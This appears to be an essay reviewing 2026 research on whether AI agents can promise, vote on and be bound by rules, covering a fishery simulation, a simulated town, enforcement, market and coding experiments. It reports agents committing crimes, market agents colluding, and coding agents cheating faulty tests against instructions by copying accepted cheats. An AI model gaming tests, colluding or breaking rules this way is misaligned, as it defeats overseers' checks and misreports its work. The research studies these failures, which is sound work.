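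People learn to keep promises from parents and teachers, and we still think they can make them, so an agent that keeps promises because of its instructions doesn't seem to be only following orders. It seems more important whether the agent still treats a promise as a reason to act when its other instructions conflict with it, which experiments so far have hardly tested.

### Whether a model's words count as a promise

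Some philosophers would object to all these experiments on the grounds that a language model can't make a promise. One reason, which *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) draws from work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, is that such systems can't follow through after a conversation ends. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, argues that conversational agents are well placed to make some kinds of statement but not all, and that the validity of a promise depends on whether the speaker honours it. An agent with a scheduler can now act after a conversation ends, so it could meet that condition.

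Justin Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) that language models can't make promises because they can't learn or understand causal relations. On Tiehen's account, promising and other speech acts require an understanding of other minds, which in turn requires a causal theory of them. The argument depends on its claim about causal relations, but agents that privately plan to announce one dish and order another seem to be reasoning about how their words will affect other players. Tiehen could reply that they are reproducing patterns from human writing, but if those patterns keep producing the right behaviour in new situations, it becomes harder to see what the missing understanding would add.

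In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens describes a practical dilemma for the many theories that say a speech act requires the speaker to have a certain intention. If these theories are right and models have no intentions, an emailed promise may not be a promise, because the recipient often can't tell whether a person wrote it. If we keep treating such emails as promises, we have to give up the requirement. Cousens would give it up and look instead at how an utterance changes the "conversational score", roughly the shared record of what the participants may expect and demand of one another.

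Alida Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* argues that a person who promises to do something expresses a resolve to do it. Anyone who publicly expresses this resolve takes on the commitments that go with it, even if they don't have the resolve. This explains why insincere promises bind people. One could extend this account to an AI model that has no resolve at all, but Liberman might object that a speaker must be capable of resolving before it can pretend to.

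Even if models can make promises, someone has to be responsible for them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we can't treat a chatbot as simply speaking for someone else, and that responsibility for what it says seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Since a chatbot can't bear responsibility in the usual sense, either it isn't really speaking or we need a broader idea of responsibility. Those who think only the people behind the agents are bound would reject the first claim, as the tribunal in the Air Canada case did when it held the airline liable.

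The computing agents may be able to avoid some of this dispute, because casting a ballot is more like making a move in chess than making a promise. When a chess program castles, the move counts because it follows the rules, whether or not the program meant it. A vote for the cap could count in the same way once the group has a voting rule. The dispute matters more for how the group got that rule. If the agents adopted it by promising to accept the results, those promises have to be real, but no such promises are needed if their principals adopted it for them.

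## What happens when AI agents make their own rules

In 2026, several researchers set up groups of AI agents that could propose rules, vote on them and be bound by the results, roughly as the five computing agents are. The closest match is a simulated fishery in which the agents write their laws as short computer programs. Other experiments leave out a part, such as the vote or the enforcement, which helps show what each part contributes.

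### A fishery governed by programs

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five agents in charge of a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round. It can cover a shortfall from its savings, but if those run out it starves and leaves the game for good. The fish that remain after each round's catch double in number, up to the lake's capacity:

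*S*ₜ₊₁ = min(*C*ₜ₊₁, 2(*S*ₜ − *H*ₜ))

where *S* is the stock of fish, *C* the capacity and *H* the total catch. A full lake of 100 can supply 50 units every round, and the five agents need only 35. Rehm also ran two harder versions. In one, capacity fell to 65, which supports a steady catch of 32.5. In the other it fell to 56, which supports only 28. Five agents with no savings would then reduce the stock from 56 to 42 and from 42 to 14, and in the next round some of them would starve. Four agents could live on 28 units a round indefinitely.

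The agents could respond by making laws:

1. After fishing, they discuss the situation, and each may propose a law as a Python program. A law can set catch limits, move savings, spend from a shared treasury, change penalties or remove a member.
2. Software tries the law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic constraint, for example by creating resources from nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it.
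3. The agents see a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a list of its immediate effects, and they vote. A simple majority is enough.
4. The law then runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

By default, the program takes back everything an agent catches above its limit. A catch limit therefore works much like a 20-unit cap built into the program that allocates computing time.

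Rehm used eight models and ran each version of the game 40 times with laws and 40 times without. A run succeeded if the community reached round 12 and nobody starved. Members that the others had voted out did not count as starving.

| Lake's capacity | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

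Agents in the runs without laws could still talk to one another, so the 22.5-point gain in the first row is a gain over discussion alone. The result is promising but uncertain. In 12 matched pairs of runs, only the run with laws succeeded, and in three, only the run without laws did. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21%. The gain disappeared in runs with too few fish.

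### The laws that agents voted down

The agents thought of ways to save the community. In the harshest version, they wrote 118 bills that would have removed named members at once. Of these, 91 would have removed two or more members, and only one of the 91 passed. It named four members, including its author, and three of the four voted yes. The run in which it passed was the only one of the 40 in which the community reached the end without starvation.

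Some of these bills were probably harsher than necessary, since a full lake could have supported four agents. But the agents were reluctant to remove anyone. Across all three versions of the game, bills to remove a named member passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35.4% for catch limits.

The wording of the ballot made a large difference to how the agents voted. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed when its removal clause would take effect. The law received 8.3% of votes in favour when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, compared with 54.7% when the removal would happen in a later round, so that the ballot listed no one as removed. Two thirds of the voters who saw the law's summary mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not simply missed the clause.

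One respectable reason to prefer laws of the second kind is that people who disagree about outcomes may still agree on general rules if they don't know how the rules will affect them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) draws on this idea, which comes from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Rehm's follow-up makes it less likely that this kind of ignorance led the agents to choose impartially. Approval was 15.0% when one agent would be removed immediately but the ballot didn't identify it, and 32.6% when the ballot named an agent to be removed later. Delay seems to have made removal easier to accept even when the voters knew whom it would affect.

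By inference, the computing agents might find it easier to agree on day one to cut back the largest job in a shortage than to vote on day two to cut back the 35-unit job. Once a program carries out the rule, the agent whose job is cut back can't escape it alone.

Adding a sentence to the ballot could also change whether agents approved their own removal. When fish were scarcest, they did so 34% of the time. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and advice to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Whoever words the ballot can therefore have more influence than any voter, even if every vote is counted correctly.

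Rehm tried three changes to the harshest version. Letting the agents reason at length before proposing and voting raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all 11 successful runs involved removing members. Starting the treasury with 100 units also raised the rate to 27.5%, but all five members survived in ten of these 11 successful runs because they passed laws to share out the reserve. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the rate only to 15.0%, which was not a statistically significant increase. That agent approved every bill to remove a member but enacted slightly fewer laws overall than the majority did. So majority voting blocked some useful laws, but most runs still failed without it.

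### A town without enforcement

Software carries out a fishing law, but it did not enforce the most important rules in the simulated town that Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes. The company ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents that kept their memories throughout. Agents could make proposals, which needed 70% approval to pass. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), reporting a crime at the police station had no effect, and nobody was ever punished. The designers wanted to see whether agents would follow shared rules without enforcement.

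| Model behind the agents | Recorded crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died within about four days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All ten survived |

These figures come from one representative run for each model. The Claude agents' restraint probably came more from the model than from the town's rules, because the Gemini agents had the same rules and ignored them. It is therefore weak evidence that rules can hold without enforcement. The restraint also depended on which other agents were in the town, since Claude agents did commit crimes in the mixed town.

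Their voting record is also weak evidence, because they voted in favour 98% of the time across 58 proposals, leaving hardly any dissenters for a decision to bind. Some votes did have real effects. An agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Mira accepted the group's decision but had also voted for it, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if Mira had resisted.

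*Emergence World* (2026), the platform's technical paper, reports that under the town's constitution, responsibility continues "across versions, forks, and identities" unless the agents revoke it by consensus. If the computing agents had adopted this rule, the day-two instances would have had to answer for what the day-one voters agreed to. However, the town's designers wrote the rule, although the agents could propose amendments. Without enforcement, it could only give an agent a reason to accept its predecessor's commitments.

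### Punishing and preventing

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town to test the effects of enforcement. They used only Grok agents because Grok's town had been the most violent. In one arrangement, software checked each action and blocked crimes before they took effect. It stopped 341 attempts in 18 runs, and no crime succeeded. In another, agents could report a crime afterwards, and the offender received a sanction if the report was proven.

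Sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In one of the studies, the typical offender committed another crime within about an hour of game time. In terms of the earlier penalty calculation, detection was good, but *w*, the weight an agent gives to a penalty, seems to have been close to zero. However, one agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and its prompt had encouraged this behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about agents with more ordinary instructions. There was some sign that more reliable proof reduced crime among the other agents.

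It also mattered who ran the enforcement. When the agents belonged to three organisations and one of them hosted the system, an honest host prevented all crime. A dishonest host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of their false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same tricks led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and all three worked on its rules, but they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data. The computing agents would face the same risk of biased enforcement if one of their five owners controlled the program that enforces the cap.

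*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling AI agents through a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe and which actions carry a penalty. A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), tests the idea on AI agents that sell in several markets and can collude by dividing the markets among themselves instead of competing. It compares having no rules, a prohibition in the agents' prompts, and a public graph that software enforces while the market runs, with a log that nobody can alter. The agents colluded less under the enforced graph than under either alternative. This supports the distinction between a cap in an instruction file and a cap in a program, although the agents neither wrote the rules nor voted on them.

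Adding rules doesn't always help. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) compared adding rules with using a stronger model. In one puzzle, 16 cards each contained a clue to the answer. Small models with a rule that brought every clue into a shared table beat a much larger model without the rule by 58 percentage points, using the same number of calls. The larger model could reason better, but it couldn't use clues it never received. Similarly, a more capable day-two instance would be no better at following a vote that nobody had recorded. In three other tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the added rules because it could work out the same things from the raw information.

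Han also simulated simple agents that had a reason to send false reports. Checking one report in ten and penalising false ones raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. If the checks could not tell true reports from false ones, no penalty made any difference, as the earlier formula predicts when the chance of detection is zero. When Han tried language models in the same role, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so there were no false reports for a penalty to deter.

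### Rulings that others ignore

Groups make general rules and also rule on particular cases, usually hoping that other members will take notice of these rulings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reason to doubt that AI agents will.

The agents were given programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code that merely tricked the test. They could submit honest code that failed, or stop and report the fault. In many of the experiments, they could see their teammates' code, marked "accepted" or "rejected". When all of that code was honest, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it included a cheat marked "accepted".

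Vaid then had an AI reviewer judge the submissions. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) cheated anyway, compared with 7% of agents working alone in an earlier experiment. In another test, the record showed a cheat as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had later reversed this and penalised the cheat's author reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests that agents copy because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the code shows them a method that passes the test. Rejecting the code removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. Suppose the computing agents reprimand an instance that got 35 units by marking its job as urgent. If the reprimand explains how it did this, the next day's instances will learn the trick from it. Deleting rejected code from the record might help, but Vaid did not test this.

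An automated check or a single reviewer made the ruling, and the researcher set the original prohibition. So the experiments show that a ruling can fail to guide other agents, but they don't show that a vote would fail in the same way. Agents might give more weight to a ruling they helped make. The results also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

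After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. A group that wants its cap to hold should therefore probably object to the first breach before the system records it as accepted.

Restarting had the unexpected benefit of making agents less likely to copy a cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Restarting the computing agents, which makes them forget their vote, could also keep them from following a bad example.

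### A constitution that nobody had to obey

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) asked language models to draft constitutions for a community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played six or seven characters, such as a libertarian and a pragmatist, who debated and then voted on each clause. The sessions produced 627 clauses, none of which took effect.

The drafters ran into the problem of the day-two instance when they wrote rules about consent, but they did not notice it. Such rules appeared in 35 of the 40 sessions, and some required an agent's consent before anyone could restore it to an earlier state, merge it with another agent or rewrite its values. Human law on consent assumes that the person who agrees still exists afterwards. Ricaud and Galushko point out that this may not be true of an agent that someone restores, copies or rewrites, and that no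 clause covers whether its earlier consent still binds what exists after the change.

The models were also vague about institutions. Of 86 clauses on ending an agent's existence, only 18 specified who could do it. Another 27 included a requirement for due process or a judgment but didn't specify who would provide it. Ricaud and Galushko take this as a limit on the models' legal creativity, but acknowledge that the debate format may have left little room for such details.

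The votes are weak evidence of agreement between separate agents, since one model played every character in a session. In some sessions, a character called the Hegemon was supposed to oppose the others, but with two of the six models it voted for every clause. The character that spoke first supplied 36% of the clauses that could be traced to a source, more than twice the share of any other character, apparently just because its file came first alphabetically.

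### Who controls the voting rule

Unlike many human legislatures, the fishing agents could not change their own procedures. Ghoroghi uses the economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between everyday rules, rules for changing those rules, and constitutional rules that govern both. The agents controlled only the everyday rules. They could repeal any catch limit, but they could not replace the simple majority with a two-thirds requirement, because the software had no setting for it.

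AgentCity, a system proposed in April 2026, deliberately keeps a similar division. Humans decide who may take part and for what purpose, and they write the procedures for making and applying laws. Agents cannot change any of this. They vote on contracts that divide up work and set budgets and deadlines, and a blockchain stores and executes these contracts as programs. The agents' human owners bear any penalties. The designers planned a pre-registered experiment to see whether such agents would share resources and get more done, but Rehm noted in September that AgentCity had reported no completed evaluation.

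The cases differ in several other ways that affect whether a decision binds.

| Case | Who set the procedure, and who could amend it | What carried out decisions | Whether members lasted | Sense in which results were binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery (Rehm) | The researcher; agents could amend only their own laws | A program, every round | Yes, with written memories, unless they starved or were voted out | Physical limit |
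| Original town (Emergence AI) | The company; agents could propose constitutional amendments | The simulation for some votes, nothing for the bans on crime | Yes, until death or removal | Physical for removals; at most a duty for the bans |
| Rebuilt town (Hyland-Wood and colleagues) | The researchers; agents could not change the checks on crime | Software that blocked or sanctioned actions | Yes, during a run | Physical where it blocked crimes; otherwise a penalty |
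| AgentCity (proposed) | Humans; agents could amend only the contracts for their work | Programs on a blockchain, with human judges | Yes, under registered identities | Physical, with penalties for owners |
| Coding teams (Vaid) | The researcher; agents could not amend it | Only a label in the record | Mostly not, beyond one task | At most a duty |
| Constitution drafting (Ricaud and Galushko) | The researchers; agents could not amend it | Nothing | Only for one session | None |

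In the market and puzzle experiments, too, the researchers wrote the rules and the agents only acted under them. None of the results in the table had legal effect, because no court or legal person backed the votes.

A collective decision may still be binding when outsiders chose the procedure. Most citizens never voted on their constitution, and company directors work under laws they didn't write. But the fishing agents never had a chance to refuse majority rule, which makes it harder to tell whether they had any duty to accept the result.

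Any three of the five members could repeal a fishing law in the next round, so, like an act of Parliament, it also bound individual members more firmly than it bound the group. To bind later majorities too, a group has to entrench a rule, or make it harder to change than ordinary rules. Ghoroghi adapts a test from Buchanan and Tullock, under which a rule deserves entrenchment if the worst harm from leaving it open to change is greater than the worst harm from being stuck with it. The people most at risk are usually absent when the group decides.

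The next day's instances are likewise absent on day one. By Ghoroghi's test, the 20-unit cap is a poor candidate for entrenchment, since an urgent job may make it harmful overnight. A rule that gives every new instance the record of past votes and the right to propose a repeal is a much better candidate.
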